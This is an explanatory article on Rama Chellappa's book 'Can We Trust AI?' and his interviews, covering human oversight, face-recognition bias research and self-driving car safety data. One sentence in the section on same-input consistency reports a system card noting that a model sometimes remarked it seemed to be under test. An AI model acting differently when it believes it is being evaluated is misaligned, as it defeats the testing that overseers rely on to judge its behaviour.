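# Rama Chellappa's public views on trustworthy AI and AI hype

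## Chellappa, his book and the record of his interviews

Rama Chellappa is an engineer at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore who works on computer vision, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that extracts information from images and video. He became known for his work on face recognition and has recently turned to medicine. In late 2022 he and the science writer Eric Niiler published a short book for general readers, *Can We Trust AI?*, and over the next eight months he discussed it on podcasts, on the radio, at a public panel and on Reddit. His answer to the title's question was that people can trust AI when someone has tested it, its makers have declared its limits and a person makes the final decision.

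### Career

Chellappa grew up in Chennai, in southern India, where people assumed that a boy good at mathematics would become an engineer. He heard the 1969 moon landing live on the radio, and a few weeks later he saw a film of it at the American consular office because a cousin had two tickets. He told the moon landing story on AI Decodes the System, a podcast about technology and public policy, in the episode *Decoding the Book "Can We Trust AI?"*, and gave it as his reason for going into technology.

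He took his first AI course in spring 1978, as a graduate student at Purdue University in Indiana. The field got its name at a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, and by 1978 it was in what researchers call a winter, a period when interest fades because the promises have failed. Programs built on hand-written rules had disappointed people, he recalled in Singularity Radio's *Can We Trust Artificial Intelligence?*, and students worked on theorem proving and on getting computers to play checkers, backgammon and chess. "I have seen the ups and downs," he told the host. That experience helps explain why neither excitement nor alarm about AI seems to move him much. He doesn't claim it gave him foresight. In a written question session on Reddit, archived by Best of AMA, he remarked that very few people in 2011 would have predicted the return of deep learning, the technique behind most current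 AI.

Chellappa worked at the University of Southern California from 1981 to 1991, then at the University of Maryland until 2020, and has been at Johns Hopkins since, according to Academia Europaea's *Rama Chellappa*. He chaired Maryland's electrical and computer engineering department from 2011 to 2018, according to University of Maryland's *Chellappa Named College Park Professor by President Pines* (2020). His face recognition research included detailed models of the face based on its shape, texture, and bone and muscle structure. He also led a team that designed a high-accuracy recognition system under Janus, a US government research programme, as Biometric Update's *AI computer vision and facial recognition pioneer and Nuggets COO each honored* reported when Johns Hopkins hired him. He had been interested in unmanned vehicles since the early 1990s. He therefore answers interviewers' questions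 about biased face recognition and unreliable self-driving cars as someone who has built such systems and has both knowledge of them and a stake in them.

Chellappa holds a chair in electrical and biomedical engineering at Johns Hopkins, and at the time of the interviews he was also chief scientist of the university's Institute for Assured Autonomy. His laboratory works with clinicians on gait analysis, signs of autism in children as young as 14 months, monitoring stroke patients through their faces, pathology, and eye care. The National Academy of Engineering elected him in February 2023, a few months into the book's publicity, according to the University of Maryland's *Three faculty members elected to National Academy of Engineering* (2023).

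### The book

Chellappa and Niiler's *Can We Trust AI?* was published in the United States in November 2022, although European booksellers date the paperback to January 2023. It belongs to Johns Hopkins Wavelengths, a series in which the university's Bloomberg Distinguished Professors present their research to the public. Chellappa told Amber Ivey, host of AI Decodes the System, that people were getting their idea of AI from films such as *I, Robot* and the *Terminator* series. He said there were also real worries about whether AI intrudes on privacy, whether it is biased (here, meaning that its error rates differ between groups of people), and whether it works everywhere and all the time. He wanted a "balanced" account that acknowledged these worries and also described what AI had done well. Niiler, who writes about science for *The Wall Street Journal*, and the press's editors helped make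 the book readable.

The book's first chapter is a history and its last looks ahead. The three in between cover medicine, face recognition and autonomous vehicles. Chellappa has worked in all three areas, and he said he planned the book that way. Its discussion of trust is therefore mostly about systems that recognise something, such as a disease in a patient's data, a face or a pedestrian. It hardly covers chatbots, because it was already in print when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

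The physician Mark Huntington (2025) reviewed the book for the journal *Family Medicine*, also under the title *Can We Trust AI?*, and recommended it as a solid introduction for lay readers, among whom he counted doctors. But he found it "a bit dated" and too basic for anyone with even a little background. He listed four of the book's concerns about AI: bias, loss of accuracy on unfamiliar data, privacy, and vulnerability to cyberattack. He thought there were other significant ones but did not name them. By the summer of 2023, Chellappa was also concerned about the false statements that chatbots produce.

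At the end of the Singularity Radio conversation, Chellappa acknowledged hoping the book would give readers "some comforting arguments" against fear of new technology, a purpose in some tension with his aim of balance. When he grants a problem in the interviews, he tends to add quickly that technology improves (nobody drives a Model T any more). That is often true, but it is a prediction and doesn't show whether a given system is good enough today.

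### The interviews

The most substantial of the spoken interviews is the Singularity Radio episode, released on 28 November 2022, two days before ChatGPT. Singularity is an education company interested in emerging technology, and the host, Steven Parton, drew on his computer science studies in the interview. In three quarters of an hour, he and Chellappa discussed opaque algorithms, self-driving cars, medicine, regulation, face recognition and who is responsible when a software error kills someone.

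Several shorter appearances followed in December. An episode distributed as Podbean's *Can We Trust AI?* seems, from its description, to have covered the widest range of topics: deepfakes, image generators, an AI system that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, racial discrimination and the future of work. The directory Cliqrex dates it to 3 December. On 9 December Chellappa was a guest on a radio show for baby boomers, Feisty Side of Fifty's *Can We Trust AI?*, and on 22 December he spoke to a public radio station in Michigan for WGVU News' *Can we trust AI?* (2022). These three survive as audio with about a paragraph of description each, so they are evidence of little beyond the audiences he was trying to reach.

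Castbox dates the AI Decodes the System episode 9 January 2023, but the recording is older, since Ivey and Chellappa wish each other happy holidays and talk about ChatGPT as the latest craze. In almost an hour, Ivey asked about everyday uses of AI, privacy, careers, schooling, cars and bias, and had him explain AI to a two-year-old. WTOP, a Washington broadcaster, also had him on to talk about living with AI. Its *Friend or foe* page is undated, but a reference to chatbots that had surprised people "in the past few months" fits early 2023.

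The Baltimore panel took place on the evening of 1 March 2023, according to the organiser's page, Great Talk's *Is Artificial Intelligence Out of Control, and Is It Our Best Future?* (2023). David Ignatius of *The Washington Post* moderated. The panellists were Chellappa, Kathleen Featheringham of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, the technology executive Peter Levin and Marc Rotenberg, who runs a centre for AI policy. The source for Chellappa's remarks is a reporter's summary, Baltimore Fishbowl's *AI is here to stay but don't be afraid*, a fairly short article that covers all four panellists and ninety minutes of discussion. The Hub, the Johns Hopkins news site, also published an interview with him by Katie Pearce. A reprint is dated 6 March 2023, and the original may be somewhat older.

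The last source is the Reddit session, where Chellappa took questions from the public for ninety minutes and posted 29 replies. The archived page is undated, but the session probably took place in late July 2023. One participant had watched *Oppenheimer* "this weekend", and the film opened on 21 July. Chellappa had also just returned from Rhodes, where he had seen the fires that were burning that same week.

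After that there is less on the public record. The Daily Record's *New Johns Hopkins institute aims to make Baltimore an AI hub* (2024) describes him as interim co-director of a planned institute for data science and AI, with two buildings totalling 500,000 square feet and about 110 new faculty posts. In it he talks about jobs, talent and start-ups but not about trust or risk. He was interim director when he opened the institute's symposium on AI in daily life on 16 September 2025, according to the feed of the Johns Hopkins Data Science and AI Institute (2025). A month later the university gave the permanent post to a colleague, as reported in Baltimore Fishbowl's *Computer scientist Mark Dredze named inaugural director*. The programme of a 2027 signal processing conference includes a talk by Chellappa, IEEE's *Trustworthy AI for Computer Vision and Medicine*, so he is still engaged with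 the subject. But no long interview from 2024, 2025 or 2026 has turned up. Most of his known commentary dates from within a year of the book, so it would be unfair to read what he said about the state of AI in 2023 as a comment on AI now.

The existing interviews call for caution because most of them were publicity. Singularity Radio, for example, offered its listeners a discount code for the book. The hosts were also friendly, so Chellappa seldom had to defend an answer against a follow-up question.

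The other problem is that software transcribed both long podcasts and made many errors. On Singularity Radio, he describes the Decision Review System (DRS), which helps cricket umpires, and the transcript has "dress" for "DRS". "AI" becomes "air". A reference to a 2018 study of face analysis software contains the words "ten Mitt Romney's", probably a mistranscription of Timnit Gebru, one of the study's two authors. The transcript of the other podcast has him saying that one needs mathematical reasoning "to be a good liar", when he was talking about lawyers. Both transcripts also garble the book's answer, as "qualitative affirmative" in one and "Qualified s" in the other.

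Those errors are easy to repair, but others are not. When Chellappa tells Ivey that his own face recognition system had a gender bias, the transcript reads "it did better for males and females", so the direction of the bias is lost. Near the end of the Singularity conversation, the transcript reads "AA does not like humans". Parton had just said that people can lie about their reasons, so Chellappa very likely meant that AI does not *lie*, which is a different and more contestable claim. He repeats himself, so a passage that is muddled in one podcast is often clear in the other. Where it isn't, a paraphrase is safer than a quotation. The Reddit replies are the best source for his exact wording because he typed them himself, though they contain his own slips, such as the wrong title for his book in the introduction.

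### The terms he uses

Chellappa describes the history of AI as a change in where systems get their competence. In the early decades it came from *domain knowledge*, which is what experts know about a field, and programmers wrote it in by hand. When a Reddit user asked what the phrase meant, he said that the designer of an autonomous car should supply it with the rules of driving, such as staying in lane and signalling before a lane change. His other example was MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s that used close to 500 if-then rules about blood infections. Each rule linked certain laboratory findings to a likely cause, with a number for how strongly the evidence pointed to that organism. The program chained rules together until it reached a diagnosis, and a doctor could ask which rules it had used.

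*Data-driven AI* learns its behaviour from examples. Chellappa described deep learning, its main form today, as fitting a "non-linear hierarchical regression model" to data. Suppose each example pairs an input x, such as an image of a tissue sample, with a correct answer y, tumour or no tumour. The designer chooses a function f with a very large number of adjustable values, w, and a computer repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the average error between f(x, w) and y across all the examples. This is regression, as in drawing the best line through a scatter of points. The model is hierarchical because f consists of layers, f(x) = f₃(f₂(f₁(x))), each of which works on the output of the layer before. It is non-linear because the layers include a step whose output is not a linear function of its input. Without that step, all the layers together would reduce to a single linear formula.

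Nobody has to write down a fact about tumours in that procedure. This is the method's great strength, since experts often can't put what they see into words. Chellappa thinks it is also the weak point, because poor examples will produce poor decisions, and he wants designers to combine the two approaches. Many researchers would be less keen, because systems with more data and less hand-written knowledge have repeatedly beaten the alternatives since 2012. Chellappa said on Reddit that the contribution of data to AI's revival had surprised him too.

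His favourite example of what can go wrong is *domain shift*, a change between the conditions in which a system learned and those in which people use it. Pathology laboratories prepare samples in slightly different ways, so slides from two laboratories look different even when the disease is the same. A system trained to make few errors on slides from laboratory A can therefore be less accurate on slides from laboratory B. One remedy he mentions is style transfer, which here means converting images from one laboratory to resemble those from another.

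Unlike domain shift, which happens by accident, an *adversarial attack* is a deliberate change to the input meant to make the system fail. Levin told the Baltimore audience, as an example, that altered data could make a security scanner report a weapon where there is none or miss a real one. Answering an engineering student on Reddit, Chellappa named such attacks and bad data as the main obstacles facing AI. A common defence, adversarial training, adds doctored examples to the training data so that the system learns to handle them.

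A generative model, which produces new text or images rather than labelling existing ones, *hallucinates* when it presents false content as fact. Someone on Reddit asked whether a program assessing a scan for cancer might invent a tumour. Chellappa replied that generative models can hallucinate, and that it is difficult to predict how often they will in systems as complex as ChatGPT. Researchers have a better idea of the rate for simpler, linear models.

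In the debate about AI's long-term future, *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people can, whereas a narrow system does one job, such as reading slides. Chellappa treats AGI as a distant goal that is useful to aim for. *Alignment* is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers and users intend. It was on the agenda of the 3 December 2022 podcast, but when a Reddit user raised it in July 2023, Chellappa said he was not qualified to comment.

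## Human oversight, testing and disclosure

At the end of her interview for AI Decodes the System, Amber Ivey asked Chellappa his book's title question, "Can We Trust AI?", and he gave her a "qualified yes". He never sets out his reasoning in one place, but his separate points form a consistent argument. An algorithm is a set of rules in a computer, so engineers can test it with chosen inputs to see where it fails. They can then reduce the fault, though they can seldom eliminate it, and tell users what limits remain. A person who knows those limits reviews the output and decides whether to accept it.

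Each step relies on the one before. If testing misses a fault, the warning to users will leave it out, and the person making the decision will have no reason to look for it.

### The drug label and the cricket umpire

Chellappa thinks AI developers should disclose their systems' limits the way drug labels list side effects. Nobody can test a drug on eight billion people, he said on Singularity Radio, so the manufacturer tests what it can and warns of side effects. Similarly, if a vehicle detector fails in rain, he would warn people in advance not to use it in rain. He told Ivey that developers should also publish what data they trained a system on, how they collected the data and how they tested the system.

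A warning of this kind helps only if users can tell when it applies. Anyone can see that it is raining, but a hospital may not notice a domain shift between the training slides and its own, and the developer may not know of it either. Chellappa also seems to expect that some people will use the detector in the rain anyway.

Chellappa recommends continued monitoring to catch what testing misses. In 2023 he wrote "Trust but Verify" to a member of the public, borrowing President Reagan's phrase, and added that people need to monitor AI systems constantly and supply remedies when bias or vulnerability to attack appears. A few months earlier, he had told Parton on Singularity Radio that no developer can check everything that could go wrong, so when a system fails, the developer must withdraw it, fix it and release it again. This is sensible, but it means that some faults will harm users before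 developers find them.

Chellappa, a cricket fan, uses umpiring to explain the role people should have in overseeing AI. Players once had to accept the umpire's decision. Under the Decision Review System, a player can appeal, and officials then consult a ball tracker and a microphone that picks up a faint touch of ball on bat. They sometimes overturn the umpire's decision based on this evidence. Chellappa likes the idea of using technology alongside an expert to check the data, but he told Parton that he would not let AI overrule the expert. He believes the person must be able to overrule AI, because people with experience, such as doctors, have domain knowledge.

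The cricket analogy supports Chellappa less than he seems to think. Cricket lets the technology overrule the umpire because, on a narrow physical question, it is more reliable than a person standing twenty metres away. The rules also allow for the tracker's uncertainty by letting it overrule the umpire only when its margin is clear. When a ball hits the batsman's leg, the tracker projects where it would have gone, and if the projection shows the ball only clipping the wicket, the umpire's original decision stands. This rule is more exact than always giving a person the last word, and it could also work for AI systems whose margins of error engineers have measured.

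### Measuring what a network encodes

Chellappa's best evidence that engineers can probe an algorithm is his own laboratory's work on face recognition. A face recognition network turns a photograph into a *descriptor*, a list of several hundred numbers, and the software reports a match when two descriptors are close enough. Training rewards the network only for telling people apart, but the descriptor may also contain information about a person's sex, age or head angle.

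Dhar, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?*, a paper Chellappa co-wrote, measured how much. They used *mutual information*, which is zero when knowing one quantity tells you nothing about another and grows as it tells you more. Nobody can calculate it directly for descriptors with 512 numbers, so they estimated it with a second network, T, in a technique called mutual information neural estimation. T receives a descriptor f and an attribute a, such as the person's age, and returns a score. Half the time the attribute belongs to the face (a true pair), and half the time it comes from another face at random (a shuffled pair). Training adjusts T to make this quantity as large as possible:

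average of T over true pairs − log(average of e^T over shuffled pairs)

If the descriptors contain no information about age, true and shuffled pairs look alike and T can achieve at most zero. Otherwise, T can score the true pairs higher, and the result is a lower bound on the mutual information. The researchers trained T sixteen times for each measurement and averaged the results. They tested two networks on a public collection of photographs and video frames of 3,531 people.

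In the final layer of both networks, age scored highest, then sex, then the sideways angle of the head. In one network, the angle's score fell from 1.36 in the earliest reported layer to 0.59 in the last. It also fell during training, from 1.13 after 25,000 rounds to 0.59 after 200,000. This makes sense because a network that has to recognise the same person from several angles does better if its descriptor leaves out the angle.

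The scores need careful interpretation. Dhar and colleagues took their age labels from another program, and they warned that age may score highest partly because most pictures of a given person came from a short period, which links age to identity. They also compared the head-angle scores with the error of a simple linear predictor. Between the last two layers, the score roughly halved, from 1.23 to 0.59, but the predictor's error rose only from 11.57 to 11.65 degrees.

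A larger problem is that this method estimates how much a descriptor reveals about gender, age and pose, rather than bias to those attributes, as Chellappa has described it. A network could encode sex strongly and still make equally few mistakes with men and women. The method is better suited to suggesting where to look for bias. It is still in use. *AttriBE* (2026) applies the same estimator to networks that recognise people by their bodies, with gender, body mass index and pose as the attributes.

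### What it costs to reduce bias

In a hypothetical example of a correction, a system compares 1,000 pairs of photographs from each of two groups, with both photographs in each pair showing the same person. It wrongly rejects 50 pairs in group A (5%) and 100 in group B (10%). After engineers retrain it to help group B, it wrongly rejects 90 pairs in group A and 95 in group B. The gap in error rates falls from 5 percentage points to half a point, but total errors rise from 150 to 185, and group B has five fewer errors than before.

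Chellappa acknowledges this trade-off. He told Parton that a system with zero bias might not perform well, and that the only way to avoid all errors is to make no decisions. In the example, a system that declined to judge any of the 2,000 pairs would have no errors and no gap, but it would be useless. However, this argument conflates zero error with zero bias. A system that wrongly rejected 95 pairs in each group would also have no gap, while still making decisions.

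His own group came close to showing this. Dhar, Gleason and colleagues (2021), in *PASS*, defined bias as the difference between two groups in the share of genuine pairs a system accepts, with the match threshold set to wrongly accept a fixed share of impostor pairs. With that share set at one in 1,000, correcting for skin tone left a gap of 0.000 between light-skinned and dark-skinned faces, but it also lowered the share of genuine pairs accepted from 97.4% to 95.0%. A gap of zero is therefore possible on one set of photographs at one setting, but nobody should expect it to hold everywhere.

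PASS uses adversarial training, here meaning a contest between networks rather than the defence against doctored inputs. It passes descriptors from an existing network through a small extra model and trains that model with two penalties. One rises when a classifier can no longer identify the person from the new descriptor. The other rises when any of several competing networks can still predict the person's gender, and is smallest when they give each gender equal probability. The researchers retrain these competitors one at a time. If they retrained them all together, the gender information could move to another part of the descriptor, then move back once every competitor had adapted.

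On ArcFace, a leading face recognition network, PASS cut the accuracy of a fresh gender predictor from 82.1% to 73.7%. A second version, which suppressed skin tone as well, cut it to 68.4%. Guessing would give 50%, so much of the information survived. The effect on the gap between men and women depended on the threshold:

| Impostor pairs accepted | Gap before (points) | Gap after suppressing gender | Gap after suppressing gender and skin tone |
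|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The second version nearly closed the gap at the strictest threshold, but the share of genuine pairs accepted fell from 92.9% to 88.1%. It also widened the gap at the loosest threshold, while the first version widened it in the middle of the range.

The group's other method uses *knowledge distillation*, in which one network learns to imitate another. In *Distill and De-bias*, Dhar, Gleason and colleagues (2021) started from the finding that ArcFace relies on different regions of the face for men and for women. They trained a teacher network on men's faces only. They then trained a copy of it, the student, to identify women, and penalized the student whenever its descriptor of a face pointed in a different direction from the teacher's. Finally, they trained a third network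 on all the faces while keeping it close to the student.

At the strictest threshold, the method cut the gap between men and women from 4.2 points to 0.2. The share of genuine pairs accepted fell from 87.9% to 82.5% overall, from 88.4% to 80.3% for men, and from 84.1% to 80.0% for women. The skin tone version had the same pattern, with the gap falling from 2.9 points to 0.3 and accuracy slightly lower for both groups. The method narrowed the gaps by making the system worse for everyone, especially the group it had favoured. That might be an improvement for a police search, where the complaint is unequal treatment, but a woman whose phone no longer recognises her doesn't benefit from men having the same problem.

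Dhar and colleagues also ran PASS on a version of ArcFace trained on different data. At the strictest threshold, PASS widened the gap from 4.2 points to 8.7, this time in women's favour. These results support Chellappa's claim that engineers can measure bias and often reduce it. They also mean that a buyer would learn very little from a label reading "gender gap: 0.3 points" unless it also gave the network, the threshold and the test photographs.

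### The 2018 study of gender classifiers

Chellappa says that his group examined its own system after a 2018 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In his account, the researchers took light-skinned faces from the Netherlands and dark-skinned faces from African countries, and found that three commercial programs did badly at telling the gender of dark-skinned men and women. The study is Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, and he has some of it wrong. The 1,270 faces belonged to members of parliament in Iceland, Finland, Sweden, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa. None were Dutch. The errors also fell much more heavily on women:

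| Error rate | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Microsoft's and IBM's systems made more errors on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, so he is partly right. But with Face++, a Chinese product, darker-skinned men had the lowest error rate of any group. Averaging over men and women would hide this, which is why Buolamwini and Gebru reported the four groups separately.

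He then told Ivey about a careful follow-up by a friend at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), Pietro Perona, which suggested that hairstyle might have confused the programs. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) explained in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* that the MIT photographs were a problem because hair length was correlated with skin tone. Almost none of the light-skinned women had short hair. Chellappa remembers everyone in the pictures having short hair, but if they all had, hair could not have explained a difference between the groups.

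To separate the two, Perona and his co-authors used an image generator to make 1,000 sets of eight artificial faces. The faces in each set differed in skin tone, hair length and gender but were otherwise much the same. Paid annotators recorded how each face looked to them, and the researchers discarded unconvincing images. They then tested two gender classifiers they had trained themselves. The classifiers made the same pattern of errors as the commercial programs on photographs of the parliamentarians. On the artificial faces, they made more errors for women with shorter hair, and changing the skin tone had no consistent effect.

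This is good evidence about cause, with two reservations. Balakrishnan and colleagues did not test the commercial programs, and all four researchers had ties to Amazon Web Services, which sells face analysis software. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) partly answers the first reservation. It reports that IBM's classifier correctly identified the gender of 92% of dark-skinned women with long hair but only 75% of those with short hair. It also found unequal accuracy in a classifier that had no information about hair, so hair is unlikely to explain all of the difference.

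The Caltech result is compatible with the MIT one. Buolamwini and Gebru had warned that skin tone might stand in for other features, including "gender display norms". A dark-skinned woman with short hair gets the wrong answer whichever feature is responsible. But the cause matters to engineers, who may need more training pictures of short-haired women, not just of dark-skinned women. Hairstyle also matters in face recognition. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) names it as one of the main reasons for lower accuracy on women's faces. Hiding the hair does not reliably fix the problem. When Chellappa's group tried it on ArcFace, the accuracy gap between men and women almost vanished at the loosest threshold but grew to 41 points at the strictest.

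### "What are you comparing with?"

When people raise bias in AI, Chellappa asks what they are comparing it with. He told Ivey that he can measure an algorithm's bias but can't measure anything about human bias. Parton said no when asked whether any metric for human bias existed. Balakrishnan and colleagues take a milder view, calling bias in human judgment "notoriously difficult" to measure and correct.

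Discrimination is difficult to measure, but social scientists have done it for decades, with much the same method that Perona's group used on faces. In an audit study, researchers send out applications that are alike except for one attribute and count the replies. For a 2004 paper, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with typically white names received about 50% more calls than those with typically Black names. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters later sent more than 80,000 applications to 108 large American companies, enough to detect that some companies discriminated much more than others.

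Chellappa's point holds in part, because engineers can test software more easily and in more detail than anyone can test a person. An engineer can run a million altered photographs through a network overnight, but nobody can send one recruiter a thousand nearly identical résumés without the recruiter noticing. Audit studies are therefore much better at measuring bias among employers as a group than in the individual who reads a particular application. Correcting a person's bias is even harder than measuring it. Chellappa's question is still worth asking before replacing people with software, but answering it requires numbers for the particular decision, and he doesn't supply any. A biased program can also do wider harm than a biased person, because thousands of organisations may install it and make the same mistakes.

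### Same input, same output

He also argues that algorithms are more consistent than people. He told Parton that an algorithm gives the same output for the same input, while a person's decision may depend on how the day has gone. This is true of a face recognition network given exactly the same image file. But this consistency is less of an advantage than it seems, because two photographs of one person are never the same input, and the errors arise from the differences between them.

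A chatbot can give different answers to the same question because its model calculates a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Developers can switch the randomness off, but most people use these products with it on. Chellappa told Ivey that a child talking to ChatGPT would hear something different every time, unlike a child playing a CD.

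Probing a chatbot takes more work when its answers vary randomly. If it gives a dangerous answer to some question once in 200 attempts, a tester who asks ten times has about a 95% chance of never seeing it. Chellappa also concedes that nobody can predict well how often large models hallucinate, so it is hard to say what figure should go on their label. Probing also relies on a system behaving the same way in tests as in use. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model sometimes remarked during tests that it seemed to be in one.

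### Does the final say help?

The last step in Chellappa's argument is to let a person make the decision. He told Parton that if he declares how much bias a system has, the person can accept or reject its answer, and that people's concerns will then ease. He may be right about the concerns, but the evidence on whether this improves decisions is discouraging.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis for *Nature Human Behaviour*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was stronger, but when the person was stronger, the combination tended to outperform both. The systems in those experiments are now old, and as AI improves, it will be stronger than the person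 at more decisions.

One reason is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors, all trained to use AI, six written cases and a chatbot's advice on each. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on diagnosis, compared with 85% for the rest. Training and the freedom to reject the advice were not enough to protect them. The trial was small and the errors were deliberate, so it can't show how often this happens in practice.

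Declaring a system's bias would not have helped them much either. In the invented example above, someone who knows that the original system wrongly rejects 10% of genuine pairs in group B still doesn't know which rejections are wrong. Overruling every rejection would let in every impostor. To improve on the machine, the person needs information about the case that the machine lacks, such as a passport or something a patient mentioned in passing. Chellappa wants a doctor to decide because doctors have domain knowledge. That reason is strongest when the doctor has such information and the time to use it.

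## Self-driving cars and medical AI

A driver has far less time than a doctor to accept or reject a machine's suggestion, because a car travelling at 65 miles an hour covers 29 metres every second. Chellappa told Ivey on AI Decodes the System that full automation is "a worthy goal", but the benefits he points to are features engineers developed while working towards it: blind-spot warnings, collision alerts and reversing cameras.

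He was right about those features. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, compares the crash records of cars with and without them. Automatic emergency braking roughly halves the rate at which cars hit the vehicle ahead, and reversing cameras cut backing crashes by 17%. But in 2024 the institute reported little evidence that partial automation, in which the car steers and keeps its distance while the driver supervises, prevents crashes.

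### Keeping the wheel

Chellappa would rather drive than ride in a self-driving car, even if his insurer charged him more for it. "I like to have control of the steering wheel," he told Ivey. He also likes to see a grey-haired pilot in the cockpit, although he thinks computers do 90% of the flying on long flights. He presents both preferences as matters of comfort, not as evidence about safety.

Chellappa borrows a test of confidence from his friend Tom Strat, who worked on the Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles run by the US military's research agency. The test is how long you would dare to close your eyes while the car drives, and Strat's answer was a few seconds. Passengers in driverless taxis can now close their eyes for the whole trip, but confidence is a poor guide to safety. About 1.26 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the US, so someone could doze for years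 in a car with ten times that death rate without discovering the danger.

### Phoenix, London and Mumbai

One of Chellappa's two doubts about full automation is that a car may work only where its makers developed it. He told Singularity Radio that what works in Phoenix may not work in Hong Kong or London, and Baltimore Fishbowl quotes him saying that a Tesla that drives well in Indiana "won't do well in Mumbai". This is another case of domain shift, because road layouts, signs and other drivers' habits differ from place to place. He argues that people cope with these differences because they have common sense, which algorithms lack.

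Waymo, a sister company of Google, first offered driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. In September 2026 it opened its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 American cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The next month it added nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). This expansion suggests that a car that works in Phoenix can be adapted to other cities, such as Nashville.

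But Waymo doesn't claim that its cars work everywhere. It prepares for each city separately, keeps the cars inside a boundary, and needs permission in some states. *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) describes how two California agencies approved new territory, which the company then said it would enter gradually. The boundary serves the same purpose as Chellappa's warning label, but a passenger can't ignore it.

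Outside the United States, Baidu runs driverless taxis in Wuhan, and the Chinese company WeRide began a commercial driverless service with Uber in Abu Dhabi in November 2025. Waymo had not yet expanded abroad in September 2026, according to Holt (2026) in *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public*. That month, Uber and the British company Wayve launched London's first self-driving taxis. Wayve (2026) calls the rides "supervised", and a photograph in Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) shows a driver with his hands ready to intervene, although The Irish Times called the taxis driverless in *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets* (2026).

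Wayve is the more direct test of Chellappa's doubt, because its network learns to drive from data and it tests the same system in many countries. If Wayve can operate without a driver in London, his example will be much less convincing. Nobody appears to run driverless taxis in Mumbai, and India's transport minister said in 2023 that he would not allow them because drivers would lose their jobs.

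### Machines among human drivers

Chellappa also had doubts about mixing automated cars with human drivers. If ten people choose full automation and ten, like him, insist on driving, there is little room for misunderstanding between them at freeway speeds. If every car were automated, they could travel inches apart, like racing cars, but a country can't switch all at once. He thought freeway trucks were a promising place to start because freeway driving is more orderly. They could transfer their cargo to smaller trucks at the edge of the city.

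In practice, driverless taxis on crowded city streets came first. Waymo didn't open freeway rides to the public until November 2025. Aurora started driverless truck runs between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, but within weeks the truck's manufacturer asked it to put a person back in the driver's seat. Freeways are orderly, but mistakes at 65 miles an hour are more serious, and a vehicle can't simply stop when its software fails to interpret a situation.

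Waymo's cars drive almost entirely among human drivers, so their crash record is directly relevant to this doubt. The company's researchers measure *crashed vehicles* per million miles. If people drive 100 million miles and have 100 two-car collisions, 200 vehicles have crashed, or 2 per million miles. Counting collisions instead would give 1 per million miles and make people look twice as safe as they should, because Waymo's figure includes every collision involving one of its cars, whoever caused it.

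The crash figures for human drivers come from police crash records and traffic estimates for the same areas. The researchers leave out freeways, and in later studies they give more weight to the parts of a city where Waymo drives most. They also adjust for unreported crashes. If police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, as the US government estimates, the true human rate is 1/0.68, or 1.47 times the recorded one.

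In a 2024 paper, Waymo's Kristofer Kusano and colleagues reported 0.6 injury crashes per million miles over 7.1 million driverless miles, compared with a human benchmark of 2.8. Their 2025 study covered 56.7 million miles and found 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than the benchmark and 96% fewer injury collisions between vehicles at intersections, where drivers most need to anticipate one another. None of the 11 crash types they examined was significantly more common than in the benchmark.

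Waymo employees wrote both papers, which is a reason for some caution, but insurance claims support their findings. Ivey had asked Chellappa whether insurers would one day reward automation, and he replied that they would need enough automated cars to see the effect. In a 2024 study with Waymo, the insurer Swiss Re found two bodily injury claims in 25.3 million miles, compared with the 26 it would have expected from human drivers.

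Death rates are harder to judge because deaths are rare. A fleet with the American average of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles would still have a 5% chance of covering 238 million miles without a death (e^(−1.26 × 2.38) ≈ 0.05). Waymo's cars have already been in fatal crashes, including one in January 2025 in which a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars, so it would take even more miles to show that they have a lower death rate.

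Regulators have also found faults that don't show up in average crash rates. In October 2025 the US road safety agency opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported about twenty similar violations, some of them after Waymo tried to fix the problem, and in December the company recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars. Chellappa has long wanted designers to give cars the rules of the road explicitly, and learner drivers are taught not to pass a stopped school bus. The agency opened another investigation in January 2026 after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

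Waymo's record is weak evidence about Tesla, Chellappa's usual example. Most Teslas need a driver to supervise them, and in October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began investigating about 2.9 million of them over reports that they ran red lights and entered the wrong lane.

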